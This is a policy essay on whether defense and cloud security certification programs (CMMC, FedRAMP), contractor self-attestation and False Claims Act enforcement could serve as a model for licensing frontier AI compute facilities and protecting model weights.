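# Third-Party Security Certification of Contractors as a Model for Licensing AI Compute Facilities

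## What security certification is and what a compute license would use it for

Security certification is a formal finding that an organization meets a written security standard. Governments rely on it when they entrust sensitive information to private companies. An official who sends aircraft drawings to a machine shop, or personnel records to a cloud provider, cannot directly observe how well the company guards them. The United States has two large certification programs that use private assessors. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers defense contractors, and the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers cloud services that federal agencies use.

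A government that licensed the data centers behind advanced AI would face the same problem. A frontier compute facility is a data center large enough to train or run the most capable AI models at scale. To run one, an operator would need a compute license, which is a government permission with conditions attached. If any of those conditions concerned security, somebody would have to check whether the operator met them.

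### A company that says its doors are locked

Suppose a company stores government papers in a warehouse and says that its doors are locked. That claim means little until someone writes down which doors must be locked, when, with what kind of lock, and who may hold a key. That document is the standard, and every later step depends on it.

The cheapest check is self-attestation, in which the company formally states that its doors meet the standard and nobody visits to confirm it. The government relies on the threat of legal action if the statement turns out to be false. In a third-party assessment, a firm that is neither the company nor the government walks round the building, tries the handles, reads the key log and asks the night guard what happens when a key goes missing. In a government inspection, public employees do that work. The visit itself may be the same in both cases, but different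 organizations employ the visitor and pay for the work.

Using a private firm creates a second problem, which is how anyone knows that the firm can judge security well and did not sell the company the security measures it is assessing. Accreditation addresses this by formally recognizing that an assessor is competent and independent enough to certify other companies' security. For CMMC, The Cyber AB, a nonprofit with a no-cost Pentagon contract, accredits the assessors.

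A certifier reports on a building's security, but the government decides whether to accept the risk of using it. This decision is called authorization. An agency may refuse to keep its papers in a certified warehouse, perhaps because the papers are too sensitive for any warehouse. It may also accept a building with one weak door because it needs the space.

The two American programs divide these jobs differently. At CMMC's middle level, the private assessor grants the certification, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditing arm. In FedRAMP, according to ProPublica, the private assessor makes a recommendation, a government office decides whether to certify the service, and each agency then makes its own decision about the risk of using it.

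In May 2026, FedRAMP (2026) changed its label from "Authorization" to "Certification". The new label can mislead readers because the legal status stayed the same. Under the definitions that FedRAMP (2026) issued that June, a "FedRAMP Certified" service is one that meets the statute's requirement to be "FedRAMP authorized". In those definitions, FedRAMP also dropped the familiar name "third-party assessment organizations" (3PAOs) for the private assessors, partly because the same firms also sell advice to other customers.

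### CMMC and FedRAMP

CMMC protects government information on contractors' computers. The more sensitive part is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which agencies must safeguard even though it is not classified. Contractors holding CUI have had to follow a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171, since 2017, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the think tank CSIS. The Pentagon created CMMC in 2020, after its inspector general found that companies were applying the requirements inconsistently. The Pentagon simplified the program in 2024 and began writing it into contracts on November 10, 2025. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, and companies assess themselves. Level 2 has the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, and for companies with defense-related CUI it includes a visit every three years from an authorized private assessor, called a C3PAO. These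 visits are not mandatory at present, because the Pentagon suspended that phase in July 2026, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*. Level 3 adds 24 requirements aimed at sophisticated, persistent attackers, and the Pentagon sends its own team, DIBCAC, to assess companies. GAO puts the number of companies in the defense industrial base at about 200,000, roughly three quarters of them small businesses, though only some handle CUI.

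FedRAMP protects federal data that agencies place in commercial cloud services. The Obama administration created it in 2011, while urging agencies to move to the cloud, so that each agency would not have to vet every product alone. FedRAMP (2025) reported that only a little more than 350 services had completed its process in 13 years. By November 2026 it listed 559 certified services, and its director wants thousands within a few years, according to MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services*. To reach that number, the program is relying heavily on FedRAMP 20x, a newer route that relies on measured outcomes more than on written plans and accounts for 39 of the 559. Services fall into four classes, from A (minimal assurance) to D (significant assurance). Perplexity, an AI company, had the first service to complete the full 20x process at Class C, according to Will (2026), in *FedRAMP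 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

An AI company can therefore already pass a federal security review, but the review is designed to protect government information. People's main worry about a frontier facility is the theft of model weights, the numbers that training produces and that hold everything a model has learned. The definition of CUI that GAO reproduces excludes information that a private organization keeps in its own systems, unless it came from an agency or was made for one. A commercial model's weights fit that exclusion. FedRAMP has a similar gap. It defines a reportable incident as one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data, so a thief who copied a model's weights but left the agencies' files alone might not have caused a reportable incident. A compute license could use either program's procedures,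 but it would need its own definition of what they protect.

### Why a license needs someone to look

The federal government imposes CMMC and FedRAMP as conditions on what it buys. A machine shop can avoid CMMC by not bidding for defense work, and a cloud company can avoid FedRAMP by selling only to private customers. An operator could not avoid a compute license this way, because running the facility without one would be illegal. The government would therefore have far more leverage, but its mistakes would also do more harm. Wrongly refusing a license could idle a site worth billions of dollars, and wrongly granting one could leave the model weights exposed.

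Some conditions in such a license would be easy to check from outside. A very large data center is hard to hide, and the utility that supplies it knows how much power it draws. But an outside observer cannot see whether two employees must approve before anyone copies the model weights, or whether the password of an engineer who left in March still works. Even the operator may not notice a theft for months, because copying a file leaves the original in place. So a license with a security condition also has to settle who checks, how often, and which rooms and records the checker may open. Without those terms, the condition is only a self-attestation by the operator.

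### What lawmakers and agencies have proposed

The closest thing to a facility license has come from export control. In October 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened its "validated end-user" program to data centers abroad. A data center that met the program's requirements up front could receive advanced American chips under one general authorization, without a separate license for each shipment. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* reports that BIS said the change would ensure high standards of physical and cyber security at the sites. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country also had to assure the U.S. government that the technology would be safe.

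The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 built a larger scheme on this base. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) sets out its two kinds of approved operator:

- A "universal" validated end user had to have its headquarters in one of 19 low-risk countries, the United States included, and to meet high standards of trust and security. It could then build almost anywhere, provided that no more than 25% of its AI computing power sat outside those countries and less than 7% in any single country outside them.
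- A "national" validated end user could come from a wider set of countries but faced a cap, equivalent to as many as 320,000 advanced chips through 2027.

BIS itself would have approved the applicants. The security obligations for approved operators were due to take effect on January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). In May 2025, before they took effect, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Under guidance issued a year later, BIS (2026) still did not enforce the rule's license requirements unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

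Bills in Congress mostly regulate AI developers, and the most fully worked out of them would use private auditors. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Each would have to retain an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The auditors would verify compliance twice a year and send the results to CAISI, and the plans they review would have to explain how the developer protects unpublished model weights, Roll Call reported. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

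In July 2026 two of the draft's sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced one part of it in the House as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That bill, *The Frontier Act* (2026), keeps the licensed verifiers and has them judge whether a very large developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring are adequate. This closely resembles CMMC and FedRAMP, in which the government approves the checker and the company under review hires it. However, these bills license the auditor and would not require any facility to have a license.

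Other bills would have the government do the examining. A September 2025 bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a 2026 bill that would have NIST keep a public register of frontier models and would give the National Security Agency access to test them, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for providers that refused. Both bills cover models, and the bills that cover data centers have other aims. The same article describes a Senate bill on data centers' tax breaks and public disclosures, and the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a House bill, would stop construction of new data centers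 until Congress passed AI safeguards.

### Whether any government requires a compute license now

As of early December 2026, no government appears to require a compute license based on security certification. The most recent US rule could be mistaken for such a requirement. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) summarizes this 132-page interim rule on chip sales to data centers abroad, which BIS issued on November 16. The rule tightens controls on exports to more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes and requires new licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centers, foreign chip foundries and exporters must all investigate who owns or controls their customers. These companies therefore do the first round of checks, which cover the customer's identity.

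The tightened rules do apply directly to some operators. According to Compute Forecast's *Singapore’s AI Data Center Standard*, a data center anywhere in the world may need a license for its chips if it gives companies from China, Macau or other listed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. The White House estimated in January 2025 that 26.9 million units equaled roughly 1,700 advanced chips, so 12 million would be about 760 such chips, a tiny fraction of a frontier facility. An operator that serves no such customers can run a site of any size without this license, however poor its security.

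The US government has also begun to license AI models in practice. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) examined the licensing framework in October, when the government had not yet published it. This system too covers models rather than the facilities that house them.

### How secure is secure enough

A compute license would also need a standard, and the usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a system could probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 should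 withstand top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies.

In February 2025 Google DeepMind tied the protection it recommends for a model to RAND's levels, with higher levels for more dangerous capabilities. The SL5 Task Force has since been working out what a facility at the top level would have to contain. The task force's work matters more for certification, because an assessor cannot yet check a level defined by an attacker. An assessor can confirm that the key log exists and that the guard follows it, but judging whether the building would defeat an intelligence service that has not yet tried to enter takes people who know how such services work.

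CMMC and FedRAMP were designed to handle a large volume of assessments. The Pentagon could not send its own staff to every contractor with sensitive files, so it turned to private assessors and a checklist that many firms could apply in roughly the same way. Frontier facilities number a few dozen at most, and each would hold something that a hostile state might spend years trying to steal. With so few sites, a shortage of government inspectors is a weaker reason to use private ones. The Pentagon itself reserves Level 3, where it expects the most capable attackers, for government assessors at DIBCAC. However, the engineers who understand these facilities mostly work in private industry, and a government team would have to find people with that expertise. It is unclear whether a system built to check many ordinary contractors suits a few unusually valuable sites, or whether only parts of it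 do.

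## Self-attestation and its record among defense contractors

According to CSIS, the Pentagon mostly took contractors' word for about eight years that they were meeting NIST SP 800-171. Government oversight was thin, and contractors did badly in the audits that took place. Whether a compute license would have the same problem depends on why the contractors' statements were wrong. The audits contain a good deal of evidence on this, partly because the auditors recorded the reasons contractors gave.

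### What a company states, and who signs

At first, a company bidding for defense work had to attest that it complied, or would comply, with the standard, according to the Pentagon inspector general's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023). A written plan to implement the 110 requirements was enough, so a company could truthfully sign with many of them still unmet.

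In November 2020 the Pentagon also began requiring contractors to score themselves against the 110 requirements and report the result, using the same scale that CMMC uses now, according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *CMMC Level 2*. Pentagon staff could also check a contractor's security themselves, either by reading its security plan or by verifying its controls on site or over video. The rule applied only to contracts that the Pentagon awarded or extended after that month.

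Under CMMC, a company that assesses itself at Level 2 does so every three years and affirms every year that it still complies, according to GAO. The CMMC rule assigns this affirmation to an "affirming official", a senior representative who is responsible for the company's compliance and has the authority to vouch for it. The official affirms that the company has implemented the requirements, and will maintain them, on every system within the scope of the assessment. In all but the smallest companies, this official will rarely be the person who configures the servers or reads the logs, and so has to rely on what other employees report.

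### How the score works

A company starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it has not met, with larger deductions for more serious gaps. The lowest possible score is -203, according to *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards*, a set of slides from the Pentagon's chief information officer. A contractor could meet 87 of the 110 requirements and still score below zero if the 23 it missed were all worth five points. A few requirements allow partial credit. For example, a company loses five points if it lacks multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but three if it uses it only for administrators and remote users.

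Suppose a company has 13 unmet requirements:

| Value of each requirement | Number unmet | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 | 15 |
| 3 points | 4 | 12 |
| 1 point | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 13 | 33 |

The company meets 97 of the 110 requirements but loses 33 points for the other 13, so it scores 77 out of 110. It needs 88 for conditional certification, which would let it win contracts while it closes the remaining gaps.

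Reaching 88 would not be enough either. Snodgrass (2025), in *CMMC Update*, quotes the two conditions that apply whether the company or an outside assessor does the scoring. The score divided by the number of requirements must be at least 0.8, and no open requirement may be worth more than one point. If the company in the example fixed its three five-point gaps, its score would rise to 92, but its four three-point gaps would still disqualify it. Fixing those too would raise its score to 104. It could then put the six one-point gaps in a written plan and fix them within 180 days, unless they were among the few that the rule does not allow to wait. The rule does let companies that encrypt CUI with a product the government has not validated fix that gap later, even though it is worth more than one point.

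The arithmetic is exact, but it rests on the company's judgments about itself, including which systems to leave out of scope. Under the scoring rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a requirement that does not apply counts as met. For example, a company with no publicly accessible systems in scope gets full credit for keeping public systems separate from private ones. A company that wrongly leaves such a system out of scope gets the same credit until someone finds the error.

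### What the inspector general found

In June 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the inspector general to determine whether contractors were protecting controlled unclassified information (CUI). For DoD OIG's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), the auditors chose a nonstatistical sample of 26 from the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more. They excluded 17 because their contracts had expired, they had no CUI, or they kept it on government equipment. The auditors assessed the remaining nine and one company from an earlier audit. They tested controls at nine of these ten companies and found weaknesses at all nine.

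Seven of these companies did not enforce multifactor authentication throughout their systems, and six left known flaws open for longer than their own procedures allowed. At one company, a scan in July 2018 found 638 flaws, and 432 of them were still there in September, including 37 rated critical. Another company had not installed a fix released in 2011. The audit predates the Pentagon's scoring method, so it tested whether contractors met the standard but could not test whether they had scored themselves correctly.

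DoD OIG's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) assessed ten academic and research contractors, all of which had already assessed themselves. The auditors selected 15 of 15,187 research contracts, without a statistical sample. They concluded that none of the ten contractors met the standard, and they called relying on self-assessment "not an effective method" for determining compliance. Four contractors did not enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords, four left long-unused accounts open, and one had switched off its cloud firewall's logs and alerts. The inspector general redacted the contractors' scores in the public version, so outsiders cannot tell how far each one fell short.

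The finding that all ten contractors failed also depends on how one reads the standard. The auditors faulted five of them because they had written policies on removable media, such as USB drives, but no technical controls to enforce them. The Naval Sea Systems Command and the Pentagon's research office both objected that the standard does not require a particular technical fix. This was the only weakness the auditors listed for two of the ten contractors, so even if the objection was right, the other eight still fell short on something else.

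Neither sample is enough to estimate a failure rate for the whole industry, but both fit a pattern. By 2023 the DoD Office of Inspector General had published five such audits, covering 29 contractors, and reported across them that contracting officials had no process for verifying compliance. Four of the five found weak passwords or missing multifactor authentication. One audit, on the Pentagon's artificial intelligence data and technology, covered only two contractors but made 14 recommendations on cybersecurity weaknesses.

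A better test would compare the scores companies claimed with the scores DIBCAC's government assessors later gave them. The Pentagon does not appear to have published such a comparison across many companies, but one case is public. LOGZONE, a logistics contractor in Alabama, gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021. DIBCAC assessed it in February 2024 and gave it -170, according to Kiteworks' *State of CMMC 2.0 Preparedness in the DIB* (2026). The scores differ by 280 points on a scale that spans 313, and a fully compliant company is unlikely to have declined that far in 28 months. Because the case became public through the Justice Department's pursuit of it, it shows how wrong a score can be but is little evidence about the typical contractor.

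### What contractors think of their own scores

In May 2026 Merrill Research surveyed 302 defense contractors. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that they gave themselves an average score of +51, up from +33 a year earlier and -25 in 2022. But only 65% were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate, down from 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024. Among contractors that had undergone an outside review, 63% passed on the first try, so more than a third were not ready for it.

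CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, benefits when contractors are worried. *More than 87% of Pentagon Supply Chain Fails Basic Cybersecurity Minimums* (2022), its press release for the first survey in the series, describes the company as the largest vendor of managed CMMC services and cites a 95% confidence level. That confidence level accounts for chance variation between samples, but not for any differences between the contractors who agreed to answer and those who did not. The press coverage of the 2026 survey gives the mix of prime contractors and subcontractors but does not explain how Merrill recruited them.

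Merrill surveyed the contractors in May, two months before the Pentagon suspended mandatory outside assessments, although Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, presents their doubts as following the suspension. At the time of the survey, contractors still expected the assessments to become mandatory in November. Perhaps that expectation made companies look harder at what they had claimed. If so, their falling confidence may mean they were starting to score themselves more honestly.

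Kiteworks, which sells software for exchanging sensitive files, surveyed 273 organizations in the second half of July 2026 and got a very different headline result, with 96% confident that their score would hold up under review. Much of the difference comes from how the two companies counted. Kiteworks combined "very" and "somewhat" confident respondents, and only about half were very confident, which is lower than CyberSheath's 65%. Its sample is also unusual. Almost two thirds of respondents placed themselves at Level 3, CMMC's highest, and 38% were in Europe. The survey lists no size group below 50 employees, although most defense contractors are small businesses.

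In the Kiteworks survey, 30 respondents described their own self-assessments as only partly compliant, at an early stage or not yet begun, yet 80% of them were still confident in their scores. The group is small, but the result suggests that a company's confidence is weak evidence of its security.

### Why the statements were wrong

Some contractors probably lied, and knowingly reporting a false score can lead to prosecution. But the people in the audits were often open about what they had not done. In the 2019 DoD OIG audit, one system administrator said multifactor authentication was a financial hardship for small businesses, and an official at another company said there were too many unfixed flaws to track. In the 2022 audit, the contractor who had switched off firewall alerts said that few people had access to the project and that he trusted them. The survey averages also count against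 widespread lying. A company set on deceiving the Pentagon would claim a score near 110, yet the 2022 average was below zero. Some companies could still have lied despite the low average, and an outsider who sees only a false 110 cannot tell whether the company invented it or never checked.

In other cases, contractors misread the requirements. A representative of one research contractor thought the removable-media requirement called for a policy rather than a technical control, and the Navy's objection showed that some people in the Pentagon read it the same way. The standard also leaves many details open. It sets no minimum password length and does not specify how long an account can go unused before the contractor must disable it. In 2019 the inspector general wanted contractors to use passwords of at least 15 characters, but the Pentagon's principal deputy chief information officer refused,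 arguing that federal rules on CUI prohibited the Pentagon from requiring this. A contractor and an inspector could therefore examine the same network in good faith and arrive at different scores.

A contractor has to know where its CUI is to decide which systems the score should cover, and the government often failed to give contractors the information they needed. In 2019, DoD OIG auditors found that contracting offices did not reliably mark documents containing CUI, tell contractors which kind they would receive, or track which contracts involved it. Contractors were still complaining in September 2026 that officials marked CUI inconsistently, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Outsourcing makes it even harder to tell what the score should cover. One company in the 2019 audit left vulnerability scanning to its parent, which sent it patches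 to install but never the list of flaws, so the company could not have described its own weaknesses accurately.

The audits best support a simpler explanation, that contractors did not expect anyone to check. The Pentagon had not verified security at eight of the ten research contractors in the 2022 audit, and four of the ten contracting officers had never asked for a security plan. An Army contracting officer did not know of any requirement to verify contractors' controls. A Navy representative responsible for four of the ten contractors met with them only to confirm that they had policies.

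Some contractors made security changes only after auditors arrived, though they could have made them years earlier. Two contractors in the 2019 audit introduced full multifactor authentication while it was under way. One of the ten research contractors corrected a login setting during its audit, and another disabled USB access on its workstations in response to the draft report. One visit was not always enough. In May 2017, auditors found that one missile defense contractor relied on passwords alone, and when they followed up in November 2018, it had still not finished converting its 200 workstations.

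### The case for taking a company's word

In July 2026, the Pentagon fell back on self-attestation, together with some government-led evaluations. The most obvious advantage of self-attestation is its lower cost. According to CSIS, the Pentagon estimated that a first outside assessment at Level 2, with the affirmation, would cost a small company about $102,000. Roughly $31,000 of that would go to the assessor, and the rest would cover preparation, paperwork and staff time. A company that assesses itself avoids the assessor's fee, though a careful one still has to gather much of the same evidence.

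Self-attestation also spares contractors the wait for an assessor. A contractor can score itself this week and bid next week, and it can correct the score on the day it fixes a problem or discovers a new one. An outside certification generally lasts three years, during which the company's network may change almost completely. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, has said that CMMC should depend less on assessments at a single point in time, SC Media reported. In principle, self-attestation suits that aim because the company's own staff are there every day.

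An honest self-assessment also gives a company a list of things to fix, a benefit that critics of self-assessment tend to overlook. Such fixes may explain part of the rise in average scores since 2022. The 2026 survey was the first in which at least four in ten contractors reported having each of five key protections, including multifactor authentication and secure backups. Contractors reported those protections themselves, so this evidence has the same weakness as the scores, but at least some of the improvement is probably real.

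Most of these advantages matter less for a frontier compute facility. A $31,000 fee is trivial beside the cost of the site, and a few dozen operators would not create a queue like the one thousands of small manufacturers face. A company's ability to report changes quickly would still be valuable, and a license could require such reports in addition to an outside check.

### Which causes would persist at a large AI company

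A large AI company should find it easier to comply than a struggling machine shop, because it can afford multifactor authentication and employs people who understand the requirements. Ignorance and lack of money explain a fair share of the failures in the audits, and those causes would mostly disappear.

The audited companies were not all small or amateurish. The nine contractors from the 2019 sample held 3,374 contracts between them. At least two of the ten research contractors in the 2022 DoD OIG audit had chief information security officers, and both still had weaknesses. One of the two had postponed multifactor authentication during the pandemic and was waiting for chips it needed to encrypt its workstations. Its security staff knew about both gaps but had not closed them.

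Expertise would also do little to resolve vague requirements. A standard for protecting model weights against state hackers would be newer than NIST SP 800-171 and have fewer settled interpretations, so specialists would disagree about it just as the Navy and the inspector general disagreed about USB drives. A skilled security team may even be better at finding a reading under which its current setup passes. If one plausible reading would delay a training run by months, people under pressure will tend to find another more convincing, even when they are acting in good faith.

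AI companies would face a different boundary problem. An AI company knows which of its files are most valuable without a government office marking them, but it may have more trouble listing every place where they exist. Copies of the model weights may sit on training clusters, on the servers that answer customers, in backups, and with a cloud provider that owns the building. If one company operates the facility and another develops the model, each could attest truthfully to its own part while neither covers the connection between them. A license could reduce this risk by requiring a single attestation that covers every system able to read the weights, regardless of who owns it.

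Operators of AI compute facilities would probably face more pressure to overstate their security than contractors did. A contractor with a bad score risks losing some contracts, whereas an operator with a bad score might have to shut down its site while competitors keep training. However, many employees at a large company would know the real state of its security, which makes a false statement harder to keep secret. It is unclear which effect would be stronger.

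The government decides whether to check a company's attestation, regardless of the company's own expertise. An agency licensing compute facilities would be better placed to check than the Pentagon, which had 183,562 active contracts in October 2023 and could not say which contractors held controlled unclassified information (CUI). The agency would have a list of a few dozen addresses and could tell every operator in advance that an inspector would come to check the facility against its attestation.

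## False Claims Act liability for untrue security claims

When the Pentagon fell back on self-attestation in July 2026, it came to depend more on the False Claims Act, which Congress passed during the Civil War to deal with fraudulent contractors. The Act makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money liable for triple damages and penalties. This gives companies a reason to tell the truth even without an inspection, and the Act also pays employees who report a lie. A licensing agency could not simply rely on it, however, because the Act protects public money and a compute license might not involve any.

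### What the government has to prove

Cases under the Act are civil, so the government only has to show that its account is more likely true than not. It must show that someone claimed money from it, usually by sending an invoice, that the claim was false, and that the company knew it was false. The falsehood must also have been material, meaning it could have influenced the decision to pay.

An invoice can be false even if it doesn't mention security. *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) concerned a clinic that billed Medicaid for therapy by unqualified staff. The Supreme Court held that a bill can be fraudulent if it describes a service but leaves out a violation that makes the description misleading. A company can also be liable for accurate invoices if it won the contract by lying.

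*Escobar* also set a demanding test for materiality. A requirement is not material merely because the government calls it a condition of payment. If officials know that a company is violating a requirement and pay in full anyway, their payment is strong evidence that the requirement is not material. This could help defense contractors, since the Pentagon long did little to check compliance. Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, made a similar argument, noting that the government had hired other companies it knew were not fully compliant. The judge said the court could not "speculate" about how far those companies had fallen short, according to JD Supra.

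Under the False Claims Act, a company "knows" a claim is false if it is aware of the falsehood, deliberately avoids finding out, or recklessly disregards the risk. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the test is what the company itself believed when it made the claim. A company therefore cannot escape liability because its lawyers later find a reasonable reading of the rule that it did not hold at the time. This matters for NIST SP 800-171 because the standard is so open to interpretation. A contractor has a good defense if it honestly thought a written policy on USB drives was enough, but it may have none if its engineers had warned that the policy fell short.

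### Triple damages, penalties and whistleblowers

A company that loses pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The penalties the Justice Department set in 2025 run from $14,308 to $28,619 per claim. The loss is much harder to establish. Suppose a contractor falsely reports a high security score, wins a $10 million research contract and sends 24 monthly invoices. The research itself is fine and nobody steals anything. A court could value the government's loss in several ways:

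| What the court finds | Loss | Triple damages | Penalties on 24 invoices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government got the research it paid for | $0 | $0 | $0.34–0.69 million | $0.34–0.69 million |
| The government also paid for security worth $500,000 | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $0.34–0.69 million | $1.84–2.19 million |
| The government would never have signed | $10 million | $30 million | $0.34–0.69 million | $30.3–30.7 million |

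The same lie could therefore cost the contractor less than $1 million or more than $30 million. The range was even wider in the Aerojet case. The whistleblower claimed $19 billion, three times the total of all invoices paid under the contracts, while Aerojet argued that the government had lost nothing because it received its rockets, according to Morrison Foerster's *Cyber Compliance on Trial*. The judge thought that the government had also contracted for the safe storage of its technical data, but left the amount of damages for trial, and the parties settled before a jury decided it.

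Private citizens can bring these cases on the government's behalf. The whistleblower files a lawsuit, initially under seal, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. If the department declines, the whistleblower can continue the case alone. A successful whistleblower typically receives 15% to 30% of the recovery, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. In the middle row of the table, that share would be roughly $280,000 to $660,000.

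### The Justice Department's cyber-fraud effort since 2021

On October 6, 2021, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco announced a Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative aimed at companies that knowingly sold deficient security products, misrepresented their security practices or failed to report incidents as their contracts required. The effort has outlasted the administration that began it. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the Justice Department recovered more than $52 million in cybersecurity cases, triple the previous year's amount, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *The DOJ's Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working* attributes the money to nine settlements.

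Cybersecurity is still a small part of the Justice Department's work under the Act, accounting for less than 1% of recoveries in fiscal 2025. Total recoveries that year were a record $6.8 billion, of which the department attributes more than $5.7 billion to health care. The department published the 2025 totals in January 2026, so it will probably publish its fiscal 2026 figures in about a month.

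### What companies claimed and what was true

MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is the most useful case because the company admitted the facts. It told the Pentagon in January 2021 that it had scored 104 out of 110 on NIST SP 800-171, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually -142. MORSECORP left the 104 in the Pentagon's system for another 11 months and corrected it three months after receiving a subpoena. Its admissions don't show that it knew the score was wrong when it first reported it, but it could hardly claim not to know after the consultant's report.

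The government alleged that Georgia Tech reported a campus-wide score of 98 in December 2020 although it had no campus-wide computer system, and that the score described a "fictitious" environment. The Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* adds that a laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defense research allegedly ran without antivirus software until December 2021. Georgia Tech denied the allegations, generally arguing that its contracts were for basic research and exempt from some of the rules, according to Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025).

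Penn State's scores showed that it had not met certain requirements, but it allegedly misstated when it would meet them, and it did not follow through on its plans, according to the Justice Department's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M*. A license that let operators open a site before fixing every gap would invite the same kind of false promise.

Most of the other cases concern companies that allegedly ignored requirements while sending invoices. The Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M* alleges that Raytheon worked on 29 defense contracts and subcontracts using an internal development system that had no security plan. Nightwing shared in the settlement because it had since acquired part of the business. On the second day of trial, Aerojet settled a claim that it had misrepresented its compliance, according to the Justice Department's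 *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million*. Aerojet had told the government about some of its shortcomings, but the two sides disputed whether it had disclosed all of them.

At least three more companies settled in the second half of 2026. Honeywell's alleged security failures involved one network between April 2020 and December 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026). In November, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million over contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA, according to Starks's *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (2026). They allegedly stored sensitive data with a cloud company that lacked proper safeguards, and did not write or update required security plans. The same month, Johnson Controls settled cybersecurity allegations related to its heating, ventilation and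 other building work for NASA and three federal departments, according to AiSeek's *Johnson Controls agrees to pay $5 million to resolve federal cybersecurity allegations* (2026).

| Company | Settled | Amount | Who sued, and their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million | Former employee, $2.61 million |
| Penn State | 2024 | $1.25 million | Former chief information officer of a laboratory, $250,000 |
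| MORSE | 2025 | $4.6 million | Head of security, $851,000 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million | Former director of engineering, $1.51 million |
| Georgia Tech | 2025 | $875,000 | Two former members of the security team, $201,250 together |
| Honeywell Aerospace | 2026 | $2.04 million | Former employee, $375,823 |
| ILC | 2026 | $13 million | Former director of cybersecurity, $2.35 million |
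| Johnson Controls | 2026 | $5 million | Former employee, $850,000 |

Apart from the facts MORSE admitted, these are allegations that the companies paid to settle, and no court found any of the eight liable.

### The criminal case over a cloud platform

On December 10, 2025, the Justice Department announced that a grand jury had indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at a government contractor. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Charges Former Executive in Criminal Case Alleging Cybersecurity Compliance Fraud* lists the charges as major government fraud, wire fraud and obstruction of a federal audit. The indictment does not name the company, but Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) identifies it as Accenture Federal Services.

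Prosecutors allege that between March 2020 and November 2021 Hillmer falsely told agencies that a cloud platform had the security controls FedRAMP and the Pentagon required, and hid its deficiencies from auditors. The company's customers included the Army, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor over Alleged Misrepresentations* (2026). A colleague and an outside firm had allegedly warned Hillmer that the platform did not comply. Accenture told reporters it had itself reported the matter to the government after an internal review, according to ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Cloud Fraud* (2025).

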